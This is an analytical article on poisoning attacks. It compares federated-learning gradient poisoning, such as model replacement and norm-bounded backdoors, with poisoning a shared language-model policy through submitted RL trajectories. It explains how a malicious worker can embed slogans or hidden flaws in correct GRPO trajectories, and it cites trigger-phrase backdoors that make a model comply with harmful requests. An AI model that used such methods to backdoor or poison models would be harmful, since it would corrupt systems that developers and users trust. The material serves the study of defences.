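# Poisoning a shared policy with trajectories alone, compared with poisoning federated gradients

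## What a worker sends, and who computes the rest

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. Each step follows a gradient, a list with one entry per parameter that gives the direction of a small change that would improve the model's score on some examples. Companies usually train models in one data centre, on machines they control. Some projects instead spread the work over strangers' machines, such as phones, gaming PCs and rented servers. These projects have to allow for the possibility that some of the strangers will try to spoil the model or teach it something of their own, which researchers call poisoning.

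How much harm one malicious worker can do depends on what it sends. In federated learning, workers send changes to the parameters and a server averages them. In a newer arrangement for reinforcement learning, workers send only text that the model wrote on their machines, and a trusted trainer computes the parameter changes. It seems plausible that a malicious worker has less power in the second arrangement, because it can fabricate text but the trainer still computes the changes from that text. It is harder to say how much less power it has.

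### One federated round

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced federated learning at Google with phones in mind. Typed messages and photos make good training material, but they are private, so the data stays on the device and only the result of training on it leaves. A round goes like this:

1. The server picks a random subset of the participating devices, called clients, and sends them the current model $\theta_t$.
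2. Each client trains its copy on its own data, often for several passes, and ends up with a slightly different model $\theta_i$.
3. Each client sends back the difference, $\Delta_i = \theta_i - \theta_t$. This is its update.
4. The server averages the updates and adds the result to the model.

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write the last step in a form that is convenient for studying attacks. With $\theta$ for the model, it reads

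$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Delta_i$$

where $N$ is the number of participants in total, $m$ is the number the server picked this round, and $\eta$ is the server's learning rate. If $\eta = N/m$, the new model is the plain average of the $m$ models that came back. A smaller $\eta$ moves the shared model only part of the way there.

The original rule of McMahan and colleagues weighted each client in proportion to its number of training examples. The server has to trust the client to report that number accurately. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark suite for attacks on federated learning, weights all clients equally in its baseline and mentions the risk that malicious clients could exaggerate their dataset sizes to gain influence.

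An update is usually the result of many gradient steps. A client with 600 examples that makes five passes in batches of ten takes 300 training steps before it reports anything, and the server receives only the final result. As Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out, the server by design cannot see how a client produced its update, and existing frameworks do not verify that the client trained correctly. A client can therefore send any numbers as $\Delta_i$, even ones that did not come from training. It can also multiply an update by a large factor $\gamma$ before sending it, which is how model replacement works.

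*Covenant-72B* (2026) describes pre-training a 72-billion-parameter language model over the internet, with participation open to untrusted machines. Each machine trained locally for a stretch, compressed the resulting change in the weights (a "pseudo-gradient") more than 146-fold, and sent it. The scale is very different from that of a phone keyboard model, but the worker still sends a proposed change to the parameters.

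### One reinforcement learning step with outside workers

In reinforcement learning, the model writes an attempt, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring text more likely. The model has no correct text to copy. The model is called the policy, and it is a probability distribution over the next token (a word or a piece of one). A complete attempt at one prompt is called a trajectory. For mathematics and programming, the score can come from a fixed rule, such as whether the final answer matches or the code passes its tests. This kind of score is called a verifiable reward.

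Generating trajectories takes most of the time in this kind of training. Hugging Face's *Keep the Tokens Flowing* (2026), a survey of 16 open-source libraries for such training, estimates that a 32-billion-parameter model takes about 3.7 hours to generate 512 trajectories of 32,000 tokens each on a single high-end GPU. To address this, the surveyed libraries have converged on running generation and training at the same time on separate pools of machines. With this separation, the machines that generate trajectories can belong to someone else.

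Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-2*, took that step at the company Prime Intellect. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model with text from contributors' machines, and anyone could contribute. Templar Research's *grail-v0* divides the work the same way, into "miners" that write trajectories, validators that verify them and a trainer that updates the model. A step in INTELLECT-2 went roughly as follows:

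1. The trainer published its current weights through relay servers. The file was 62 GB and took about 14 minutes to reach everyone.
2. Workers loaded the weights and wrote 16 trajectories for each of 256 prompts, 4,096 in all.
3. Workers uploaded the results, and validators accepted or rejected each file after checking, among other things, that the right model had processed the text.
4. The trainer read the accepted files, computed the probability of every token with its own copy of the model, computed the loss, and updated the parameters in eight smaller steps of 512 trajectories.

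Each worker receives a full set of weights and sends back text with a few accompanying numbers. Together, the workers did about 4.5 times as much computing as the trainer. Because broadcasting the weights takes time, the text always comes from a policy at least two steps old.

### How the trainer turns text into an update

INTELLECT-2 used a modified form of Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, a method that Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *DeepSeekMath*. For one prompt $q$, the policy writes a group of $G$ trajectories $o_1, \dots, o_G$, which earn rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each trajectory then gets an advantage, which measures how well it did compared with the rest of its group:

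$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the prompt is 17 × 6 and $G = 4$. One trajectory ends in 102 and gets a reward of 1. The other three end in 92, 112 and 23 and get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct trajectory has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.73, and each wrong one has about −0.58. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, with $G-1$ in the denominator, would get 1.5 and −0.5.) The four advantages sum to zero. If all four trajectories had been right, every advantage would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the group. INTELLECT-2 left such groups out and kept collecting until it had a full batch with non-zero advantages.

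The advantages go into an objective, which the trainer tries to increase. Every token contributes one term:

$$s_{i,t} = \min\Big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

The objective averages these terms within each trajectory, and then averages the results over the group:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{\sum_t s_{1,t}}{|o_1|} + \dots + \frac{\sum_t s_{G,t}}{|o_G|}\right)$$

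The factor $\rho_{i,t}$ compares two probabilities of the same token:

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_{i,t}\mid q, o_{i,<t})}$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the length of trajectory $i$ in tokens, $o_{i,t}$ is its $t$-th token, and $o_{i,<t}$ is the tokens before it. The current policy is $\pi_\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is an earlier version. Their quotient $\rho_{i,t}$ is the importance ratio, which is above 1 if the token has become more likely since the earlier version and below 1 if less likely. The clip function leaves $\rho_{i,t}$ unchanged inside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ and otherwise replaces it with the nearer end of the range. The loss is $-J$. The full version in *DeepSeekMath* also subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which several later systems shrink or drop.

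INTELLECT-2 uses $\varepsilon = 0.2$. Suppose a token in the correct trajectory had probability 0.50. If earlier updates have raised it to 0.55, the ratio is 1.1, the term is 1.91, and the gradient still raises the token's probability. At 0.65, the ratio is 1.3, the unclipped product is 2.25, and the clipped product is 2.08. The term is the smaller of the two, 2.08, which doesn't change with $\theta$, so it no longer raises the token's probability.

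For a wrong trajectory, the push stops once the ratio falls below 0.8, but no matching limit applies when the ratio rises. If a token in a wrong trajectory has become more likely, the minimum is the unclipped product, however large the ratio is. Jaghouar and colleagues traced sudden spikes in their loss to this missing limit and capped the ratio at 4 for negative advantages.

Implementations also differ in how they average. In the formula above, every trajectory counts for $1/G$ of its group, whatever its length. The popular variant DAPO, whose objective *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) writes out, allows different lower and upper clip limits and averages over all the tokens in the group instead. In a group with one trajectory of 1,000 tokens and three of 200, the long one then has 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%. INTELLECT-2 also averaged by token, so the length of a submission affected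 its weight.

In INTELLECT-2, the trainer recomputed the probabilities for $\pi_{\text{old}}$ with its own weights at the start of each step, because the values from the workers' software were numerically unstable. This also removed the workers' control over those values. At the first update, both policies in the ratio are the same, so every token has a ratio of exactly 1, even in a sentence that the policy would almost never have written. The clip range therefore limits how far the policy moves during a step, but it doesn't detect text that the policy didn't generate.

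Shen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Mismatch, Simple Async RL*, instead divide by the probability that the writing machine recorded when it chose the token. They report stable training with text up to 64 versions old. This seems sensible when one owner runs both pools of machines, but if strangers ran the writing machines, a malicious worker would have one more number to falsify.

### Peers who each train their own model

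Some networks exchange text but have no central trainer. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) describes one called SAPO, from the company Gensyn. Each machine has its own model, and the models may differ in size and design. Each machine answers some questions and broadcasts them with the correct answers, a description of how to check answers, and the text of its attempts. Other machines choose from this pool and compute token probabilities as if their own model had written the text, even if it would have been very unlikely to do so. They then score the text and update their own parameters. In the controlled experiments, eight small models learned this way, each after discarding any shared trajectory with an advantage of zero.

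*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies attacks on networks like this in two settings. In the *vertical* setting, each machine chooses its own prompts and writes the whole group for each one, so an attacker decides what its trajectories compete against. In the *horizontal* setting, all machines answer the same prompts and each writes part of every group. With four machines and $G = 12$, for example, each machine writes three trajectories per group, and an attacker's three must compete with whatever the honest machines write.

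The table shows who controls each quantity in the three cases.

| Quantity | Federated averaging | Central trainer with outside workers | Peers who exchange text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Client, through its local data | Trainer's rule (a fixed seed in INTELLECT-2) | Sender if vertical, shared if horizontal |
| Text | Client | Worker | Sender |
| Reward | Client, if the training uses one | Trainer in the pure form; Jaghouar and colleagues accept values that workers report | Receiver, though in SAPO the sender supplies the answer key |
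| Log-probabilities | Client | Trainer if it recomputes them, worker if it uses recorded ones | Receiver |
| Advantage | Client, if the training uses one | Trainer in the pure form; Jaghouar and colleagues accept values that workers report | Receiver |
| Loss | Client | Trainer | Receiver |
| Optimizer step | Client for local training, server for the average | Trainer | Receiver, on its own model only |

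In practice, a worker in the middle column may send more than a trajectory. INTELLECT-2 ran the model's code on the workers' machines, and its validators checked that reported rewards and advantages fell within set bounds. If a worker can report its own advantage, any argument that relies on the trainer to compute everything except the trajectory is weaker to that extent.

Federated learning has terms for the difference between the columns. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) separates data poisoning, where the attacker changes a client's training examples and lets the normal software compute the update, from model poisoning, where the attacker writes the update directly. A worker that can send only text is limited to data poisoning.

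Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that a realistic data poisoner cannot see the shared model and prepares its bad examples once, before training starts. They exclude data poisoners who see the current weights and adapt every round, because they reason that anyone with that much access would tamper with the update instead. But in a network of outside workers, every worker receives fresh weights and none can write an update. Results about data poisoning in federated learning may therefore understate what such a worker can do.

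### What the attacker may want

Some attackers only want to make the model worse. Shejwalkar and colleagues call this untargeted poisoning and measure it as lost accuracy on ordinary inputs. In their example, an attack on an image task lowers accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82%. A competitor might find that drop worth the effort, and the victim might never notice it because they couldn't know that 85% was possible.

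Other attackers want to cause a particular behaviour. In an example from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an image classifier labels every purple car as a bird and gets everything else right. Overall accuracy barely reflects such an attack, so researchers usually measure the attack success rate, which is the share of relevant outputs in which the behaviour appears.

A behaviour can also stay hidden from whatever the developers measure, for example by appearing only in response to a trigger. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models that refuse harmful requests as usual but comply when the prompt contains a set phrase. They count success only on prompts with the phrase, and separately check that the model behaves normally without it.

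The other way needs no trigger and suits GRPO particularly well. If the reward rule checks only the final answer, the rest of the text doesn't affect the reward. Suppose the correct trajectory in the 17 × 6 example also contains a slogan. Its reward is still 1 and its advantage is still 1.73, and that advantage applies to every token in the trajectory, including the slogan. Blagoev and colleagues identify this as the cause of the weakness, and they define their attacker as someone who changes the model's behaviour without lowering its reward.

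The comparison with federated learning therefore probably depends on the worker's goal. If a worker wants the model to give wrong answers and the trainer scores honestly, a wrong trajectory in a mixed group gets a negative advantage, and training pushes the model away from it. Plain federated averaging has no such filter. If the worker instead wants to teach a slogan, a bad habit or a hidden flaw, it can include this in otherwise correct work, and training will reinforce it when that work gets a positive advantage.

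Sanderson and colleagues leave GRPO out of their experiments because they consider it robust to poisoned preference data (human judgements of which answer is better) when training is centralised. That reasoning does not apply to networks where strangers write the trajectories.

### Notation

Sources use different letters for the same things, so a few need fixing:

- $\theta$ is the model's parameters, with a subscript for the round or the client.
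- $G$ is the group size, the number of trajectories per prompt.
- $\gamma$ is the factor by which a federated attacker multiplies its update. (Reinforcement learning texts often use the same letter for a discount on future rewards, which plays no part here.)
- $\varepsilon$ is the clip range in the GRPO objective. Papers on poisoning often use it for the amount of poisoned data.
- $f$ is the contaminated share, the fraction that the attacker controls.

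A value for $f$ is ambiguous unless we know what it is a fraction of. Blagoev and colleagues note that two malicious machines out of eight and one out of four both produce 25% malicious trajectories if every machine writes the same amount. In INTELLECT-2, machines with more computing power finished their batches sooner and wrote more. An attacker with 5% of the workers but unusually fast hardware could therefore supply well over 5% of the text. The same 25% of trajectories can also be a quarter of every group or all of every fourth group, and these are different attacks in GRPO.

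## How far one federated update can move the model

In plain federated averaging, a client can gain influence by scaling up its update before sending it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues worked out how large the scaling factor must be for one client to determine the outcome of a round.

### Replacing the model in one round

Suppose an attacker has trained a model $X$ that does its ordinary work well but also has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on certain inputs. The attacker wants the server's next model to be $X$. If the attacker is the last of the $m$ clients in the round, the averaging rule requires

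$$X = \theta_t + \frac{\eta}{N}\big(\Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_{m-1} + \Delta_m\big)$$

and solving for the attacker's own update gives

$$\Delta_m = \frac{N}{\eta}(X - \theta_t) - \big(\Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_{m-1}\big).$$

The attacker knows $X$ and $\theta_t$ but not the honest updates in the last bracket. Near the end of training this hardly matters. A model has converged when no small change would improve it on everyone's data taken together. One client's data may still favour a change in some direction, but other clients' data then favour the opposite change, and the honest updates roughly cancel when the server adds them up. Dropping the bracket leaves

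$$\Delta_m \approx \gamma\,(X - \theta_t), \qquad \gamma = \frac{N}{\eta}.$$

The server multiplies every update by $\eta/N$, so the attacker multiplies by $N/\eta$ beforehand.

Suppose there are $N = 100$ clients, $\eta = 1$ and ten clients take part in each round. One parameter is 0.50 in the current model and 0.53 in $X$. If the attacker sends the true difference, 0.03, the server adds a hundredth of it and the parameter moves to 0.5003. If the attacker sends 3.00, the parameter moves to 0.53. Multiplying every other parameter's difference by 100 in the same way turns the whole model into $X$ in one round. The nine honest clients barely change this result, since even if each sent an increase of 0.02 for this parameter, together they would add only 0.0018.

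Only ten clients take part, so a factor of ten would be enough if the server used the plain average of their models, which corresponds to $\eta = 10$. With $\eta = 1$ the server takes a tenth of that step, so the attacker needs a factor of 100.

With a smaller factor, the new model is $\theta_t + \frac{\gamma\eta}{N}(X - \theta_t)$, so when $N/\eta = 100$, $\gamma = 50$ moves it halfway to $X$. On a word-prediction task with that ratio, Bagdasaryan and colleagues still measured high backdoor accuracy with factors below 100, and factors above 100 didn't ruin the model's ordinary accuracy. These results suggest that a rough guess of settings such as the number of users is enough, although Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) say in *Attack of the Tails* that model replacement needs near-perfect knowledge of them.

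An older result needs no assumption about convergence. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, considered workers who send a gradient $V_i$ at every step to a server that computes any fixed weighted sum, $\lambda_1 V_1 + \dots + \lambda_n V_n$, with no weight equal to zero. They proved that one malicious worker can make the sum equal any vector $U$ by sending

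$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}U - \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_n}V_1 - \dots - \frac{\lambda_{n-1}}{\lambda_n}V_{n-1}.$$

If three workers have equal weight and the two honest ones send 2 and 4, the third can force an average of −10 by sending −36. Changing the weights doesn't prevent this unless the server knows whose weight to set to zero. In the proof, the attacker has to see what the other workers sent, which is more knowledge than model replacement requires.

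Blanchard and colleagues proposed replacing the average with a rule called Krum, which picks the single update closest to its nearest neighbours. Krum tolerates $k$ malicious workers if there are more than $2k + 2$ workers in total. The proof assumes that honest workers all draw their data from the same distribution, which is rarely true of phones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that Krum even made backdoors easier to insert. Honest updates were widely scattered, so a malicious update that stayed close to the current model had a good chance of being picked, and it was then applied without being averaged with the others.

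### The original experiments

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on two tasks. In the first, 100 simulated clients, ten per round, trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 training photos in ten classes. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds, such as green cars or those with racing stripes. The collection has only 12 to 30 photos of each kind of car. The attacker trained on all but three of each, which the researchers kept for testing.

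The second task was to predict the next word in Reddit posts. About 83,000 users were clients, and 100 of them took part in each round. The attacker chose a phrase such as "pasta from Astoria is" and tried to make the model continue it with "delicious". The server's learning rate was 1 for images and 800 for text, which makes the scaling factor about 100 in both cases.

When one attacker took part in one round, backdoor accuracy, the paper's term for the attack success rate, immediately rose to almost 100%, and accuracy on the main task stayed the same. An attacker who trained on poisoned data but sent the update unscaled failed to insert the backdoor in one round. In another test, a single scaled update inserted ten phrases at once, each with at least 90% backdoor accuracy, and reduced main-task accuracy by less than one percentage point.

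The backdoors faded at very different rates as honest clients went on training. A weak one, "like driving" followed by "Jeep", still worked after more than 20 rounds. Backdoors with unusual phrases lasted longer, probably because honest clients rarely used those words and so rarely changed the parameters that represent them. Backdoors inserted in the first rounds of training disappeared quickly, since honest updates were still large then and mostly pointed in similar directions.

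An attacker who controls several clients can submit updates in more rounds. Over 100 rounds of the image task, 1% of clients using model replacement did as well as 20% using poisoned data alone. On the text task, eight clients using model replacement were enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. Bagdasaryan and colleagues say in their introduction that matching this with poisoned data alone takes 400 clients, but in their results they give 2.5% of all clients, or about 2,000. Scaling therefore reduced the number of clients needed by a factor of about 20 on images and between 50 and 250 on text.

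These numbers come from conditions that favoured the attacker. No honest client had a correctly labelled photo of the cars in question, and the image test used altered copies of just three photos. The server put no limit on the size of an update.

### Limiting the length of an update

An update 100 times longer than usual is easy to spot if the server can look at it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues assumed that it couldn't, because of secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Even so, a server can require every update to stay below some length. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, studied this defence, norm bounding, at Google. The norm of an update is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The server replaces each update with

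$$\frac{\Delta_i}{\max(1,\ \lVert\Delta_i\rVert/B)}$$

which leaves updates shorter than the bound $B$ alone and shrinks longer ones to length $B$. (Gradient clipping by a central trainer differs in that it shrinks the gradient of a whole batch at once.) One client can then move the model by at most $\eta B/N$ per round, whatever it sends. Combining this with secure aggregation takes extra cryptography, because a malicious client won't shrink its own update.

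How much this helps depends on how far $X$ is from the current model. For "pasta from Astoria is delicious", Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured a length of 53.3 after scaling by 80, which puts $X$ at a distance of about 0.67. With that distance, the example with $N = 100$ and $\eta = 1$ works out as follows:

| Attacker's update | Length the server adds in | Progress towards $X$ in one round |
|---|---|---|
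| Unscaled | 0.67 | 1% |
| Scaled by 50 | 33 | 50% |
| Scaled by 100 | 67 | 100% |
| Scaled by 100, bound of 15 | 15 | 22.5% |
| Scaled by 100, bound of 3 | 3 | 4.5% |

An attacker that could succeed with one unbounded update needs five updates under a bound of 15, and 23 under a bound of 3. The server picks any given client about once in ten rounds, so a lone attacker would need roughly 50 rounds of training under the first bound and 230 under the second, or more if honest clients' updates undo some of its changes in between.

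Sun and colleagues tested norm bounding on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. In every round, an attacker tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. Honest updates were mostly shorter than 2. The attacker scaled its updates by 30, so bounds of 10, 5 and 3 restricted it to models within 0.33, 0.17 and 0.1 of the current one. The bound of 3 stopped the attack with almost no effect on ordinary accuracy. The bound of 5 didn't stop it, though adding a little random noise to the parameters helped. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) later proved that a version of clipping plus noise protects individual predictions against backdoors of limited size, even when attackers scale their updates.

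### Attacks that stay inside the limit

A norm bound limits what one client can do in one round, but not how many clients an attacker has or how often they take part. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already split a backdoor among five of the 100 clients in a round and reached 50% backdoor accuracy with updates no larger in norm than honest ones. In a test that used clipping and noise with 1,000 clients per round, 5% of the clients were enough for the attack to succeed on some phrases. Settings strict enough to stop the attack also seriously reduced the model's ordinary accuracy.

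Wang and colleagues wrote *Attack of the Tails* in reply to Sun and colleagues. Their attacker trains its model as usual but keeps pulling it back to within a fixed distance of the server's model, so that its update never exceeds the bound. The attacker also chooses inputs that honest clients are unlikely to have. One backdoor made an image classifier label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, and CIFAR-10 contains no Southwest planes. With one attack every ten rounds and a carefully chosen distance, the backdoor got past norm bounding, Krum and three other defences. When attacks were rarer, the backdoor still appeared, but later.

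They also give a mathematical reason to expect small updates to be enough. Many neural networks have adversarial examples, inputs that a tiny change of size $\varepsilon$ pushes into the wrong class. For a simple fully connected network, under some technical conditions, Wang and colleagues proved that changing one layer's weights $W$ to some $W'$ can produce the same mistakes on $k$ unaltered inputs, with

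$$\lVert W - W'\rVert \le \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{k}}{\rho}$$

where $\rho$ measures how well that layer tells the inputs apart. A network that is easy to fool with small changes to its input therefore also has a backdoored version nearby. The theorem doesn't guarantee that an attacker's training will find it.

The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. In the experiments by Sun and colleagues, honest clients had correctly labelled 7s, and their training kept undoing the attack. In most of the experiments by Wang and colleagues, no honest client had pictures of the planes. When Wang and colleagues gave honest clients half of the plane pictures, correctly labelled, the attack got weaker but still worked fairly well. Norm bounding probably protects common inputs much better than rare ones.

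In these experiments, attackers who only poisoned their data also got past norm bounding, by adding a little of the backdoor with each update. Norm bounding matters for the comparison with trajectory poisoning because it removes much of the advantage a federated attacker gets from scaling up its updates.

Later tests of norm bounding gave mixed results. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that a bound of 10 cut backdoor accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90% to 26%, but left it at 60% to 70% on Reddit comments. Language may be harder to protect because a backdoor can be stored in the parameters for a few rare words. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) describes an attack that changes only those parameters. Under the tightest bound that didn't hurt the model's normal performance,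 the attack ended up almost as successful as it was with no bound. On images, *FTA* (2023) found that norm bounding seriously weakened earlier attacks on three of four datasets, but its own attack still worked because it needed updates with much smaller norms.

Some attackers concentrate on a few layers instead. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, found that a small part of a network is often responsible for the whole backdoor. When they poisoned only that part, with 10% of clients malicious, two filters that reject unusual updates accepted over 90% of the malicious ones on CIFAR-10. The filters accepted at most 17% when every layer was poisoned.

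### Scaling attacks in recent work

Researchers have recently paid more attention to whether an attacker would get such chances in practice. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) re-ran well-known attacks under more realistic conditions and found that many became unstable, stopped working or visibly harmed the model. They point out that if a server picks 10% of clients at random each round, a given client has a 0.001% chance of being picked five times in a row. They also question the assumption that the server can't inspect a scaled update, since more than half of the industrial platforms they surveyed don't use secure aggregation. But 11 of the 14 platforms in the survey list no defence against poisoning, so on many of them the operator could see a scaled update, but the default software would still average it in.

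*BackFed* also uses repeated attacks by randomly chosen clients as its main test, because they are more practical, and single-round model replacement as a secondary one. Its survey of earlier experiments found that the number of attackers and how often they took part varied so much that success rates from different papers are hard to compare.

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three language models of about 7 billion parameters with ten clients, up to four of them malicious. The attackers multiplied their updates by only 1.2. In one test, they tried to make a Llama 2 model respond negatively whenever a trigger appeared. With plain averaging, the attack succeeded 44% to 92% of the time across five types of trigger. FLAME and FreqFed, two defences that filter out unusual updates, did no better overall than plain averaging. In another test, heavy noise stopped the backdoors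 but made the model's output nonsensical.

Scaling contributed little to these results. With four attackers out of ten, a factor of 1.2 raises their share of the total weight from 40% to about 44%, so most of their influence came from how many of them there were. The success rates also call for some caution, because the plainly averaged model had become extremely bad at predicting ordinary text. The new defence, FedGraph, flags clients whose updates point in suspiciously similar directions. It caught 95.5% of malicious updates and wrongly rejected 2.3% of honest ones. It's less clear how well it would work against a lone attacker, whose update has no other malicious updates to resemble. Comparing directions also doesn't limit the size of an update, so a server would still need a norm bound against scaling.

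Norm bounds are harder to apply to LoRA fine-tuning, which clients often use. LoRA trains two small matrices and adds their product to the model's existing weights, and some systems check and average the two matrices separately. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the two matrices can each look normal while their product is harmful. A limit on each matrix gives only a loose limit on the product, since doubling both matrices makes the product four times as large.

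## How far one submitted trajectory can move the policy

A worker that sends only text chooses every word, and the trainer's formulas turn those words into numbers. The worker has no update to multiply by 100, so how far it can move the model depends on how large each of those numbers can get. Figures below without a source are calculations from the published formulas and settings, not measurements.

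For tokens that the clip range leaves alone, the gradient of the GRPO objective is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_i\sum_t w_i\,\rho_{i,t}\,A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})$$

where $w_i$ is the weight that the averaging rule gives to each token of trajectory $i$. The trainer then shrinks the total if it is too long, and an optimizer converts it into a change in the parameters.

### The advantage

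Suppose 1 of the 16 trajectories for a prompt is right. The mean reward is 1/16 and the standard deviation is √15/16, so the right trajectory has an advantage of √15, or about 3.87. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, give the general formulas for rewards of 0 and 1. If $k$ of the $G$ trajectories are right, the right and wrong ones get

$$A_+=\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}},\qquad A_-=-\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

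For $G = 16$, this works out as follows:

| Right trajectories | Advantage of each right one | Advantage of each wrong one | Combined weight of the right ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 | 0.24 |

The last column is $kA_+/G$, which equals $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. A single right trajectory has the most influence when it is the only right one in its group, but the combined influence of all the right trajectories is greatest when they make up half the group.

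Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that this weight determines the update for the whole group. Let $\bar s_+$ be the average gradient of the log-probability over the right trajectories, and $\bar s_-$ the same average over the wrong ones. If every trajectory counts equally and every importance ratio is 1, the group's gradient is exactly

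$$g=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

The right trajectories contribute $kA_+/G=\sigma$ times their average, and the wrong ones contribute $-\sigma$ times theirs. Since $\sigma$ is at most one half, a group's total contribution can't be larger than half the difference between the two averages.

The ceiling of $\sqrt{G-1}$ on a single advantage also holds for rewards other than 0 and 1. If one reward is a distance $d$ above the mean, the other $G-1$ rewards must be below it by a total of $d$, so their squared distances sum to at least $d^2/(G-1)$. Adding $d^2$ for the first reward and dividing by $G$ gives a variance of at least $d^2/(G-1)$, so $d$ is at most $\sqrt{G-1}$ standard deviations. Even if a worker got the trainer to accept a reward of one million, its advantage in a group of 16 would be 3.87, whereas a federated client's scaling factor has no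 such ceiling.

However, dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies tiny differences in reward. INTELLECT-2 asked the model to think for a set number of tokens and subtracted 0.0003 from the reward for every token above or below that target. If 16 trajectories are all correct and 15 of them hit the target exactly, the one that misses by ten tokens gets 0.997 instead of 1. Its advantage is −3.87, the same as if it had been the only wrong answer.

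A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation. Bay and Yearick show that the group's weight is then $\sigma^2$, which is at most a quarter, and that a lone success among 16 has a weight of 0.06 instead of 0.24. This weakens an attacker if the trainer scores honestly. But without the division, a reward of one million would produce an advantage of more than 900,000, so a trainer using Dr. GRPO has to be certain that workers can't affect the size of the reward.

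If honest workers write the rest of the group, their successes reduce the attacker's advantage. An attacker with one right trajectory out of 16 has a weight of 0.24 if the other 15 fail, 0.09 if four of them succeed, and 0.06 if eight do. The attacker therefore has the most influence on prompts that the model can't yet solve. If the model succeeds 5% of the time, all 15 honest trajectories fail in 46% of groups, and in those groups a worker that knows the right answer gets the full advantage of 3.87.

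A worker that writes the whole group can decide how many of its trajectories fail. Blagoev and colleagues calculated that copies of a poisoned trajectory have the most combined influence when they make up about half the group, which is consistent with the table, and that they still have a lot of influence at one fifth. In INTELLECT-2, the random seed that picked a worker's prompts depended on the worker's address, so different workers got different prompts, and each probably wrote whole groups.

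Discarding groups in which every reward is the same can increase a malicious worker's share of the training data. Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, and found that 44% of groups of eight would be entirely correct or entirely incorrect. If a malicious worker's groups always have mixed rewards and the trainer discards 44% of the honest ones, a worker that submits 1% of the trajectories supplies 1.8% of those the trainer uses.

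### Why unlikely words pull harder

A language model gives every token $j$ in its vocabulary a score $z_j$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$\pi_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}.$$

If a trajectory contains token $a$ at some position, training with a positive advantage increases $\log\pi_a=z_a-\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$. The derivatives of this are

$$\frac{\partial\log\pi_a}{\partial z_a}=1-\pi_a,\qquad \frac{\partial\log\pi_a}{\partial z_j}=-\pi_j\quad\text{for } j\neq a.$$

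The push on a token's score is smaller when the model already gives that token a higher probability. At a probability of 95%, the push is only 0.05. At 0.1%, it is 0.999, about 20 times as large.

These pushes are also bounded. The pushes on all the other scores add up to $-(1-\pi_a)$, so the full list of pushes has a length of at most $\sqrt2\,(1-\pi_a)$. However unlikely a token is, this length can't exceed $\sqrt2$ (about 1.41) before the trainer multiplies it by the advantage.

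In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) extended the result to the network's internal layers. If each layer stretches or shrinks small changes by a factor between two positive constants, then the size of the gradient that one token sends to any layer lies between two multiples of $1-\pi_a$. The multipliers are products of the constants for all later layers, so the bounds can be very far apart in a deep network. They show how the gradient depends on a token's probability, but they don't give a useful number for a particular model.

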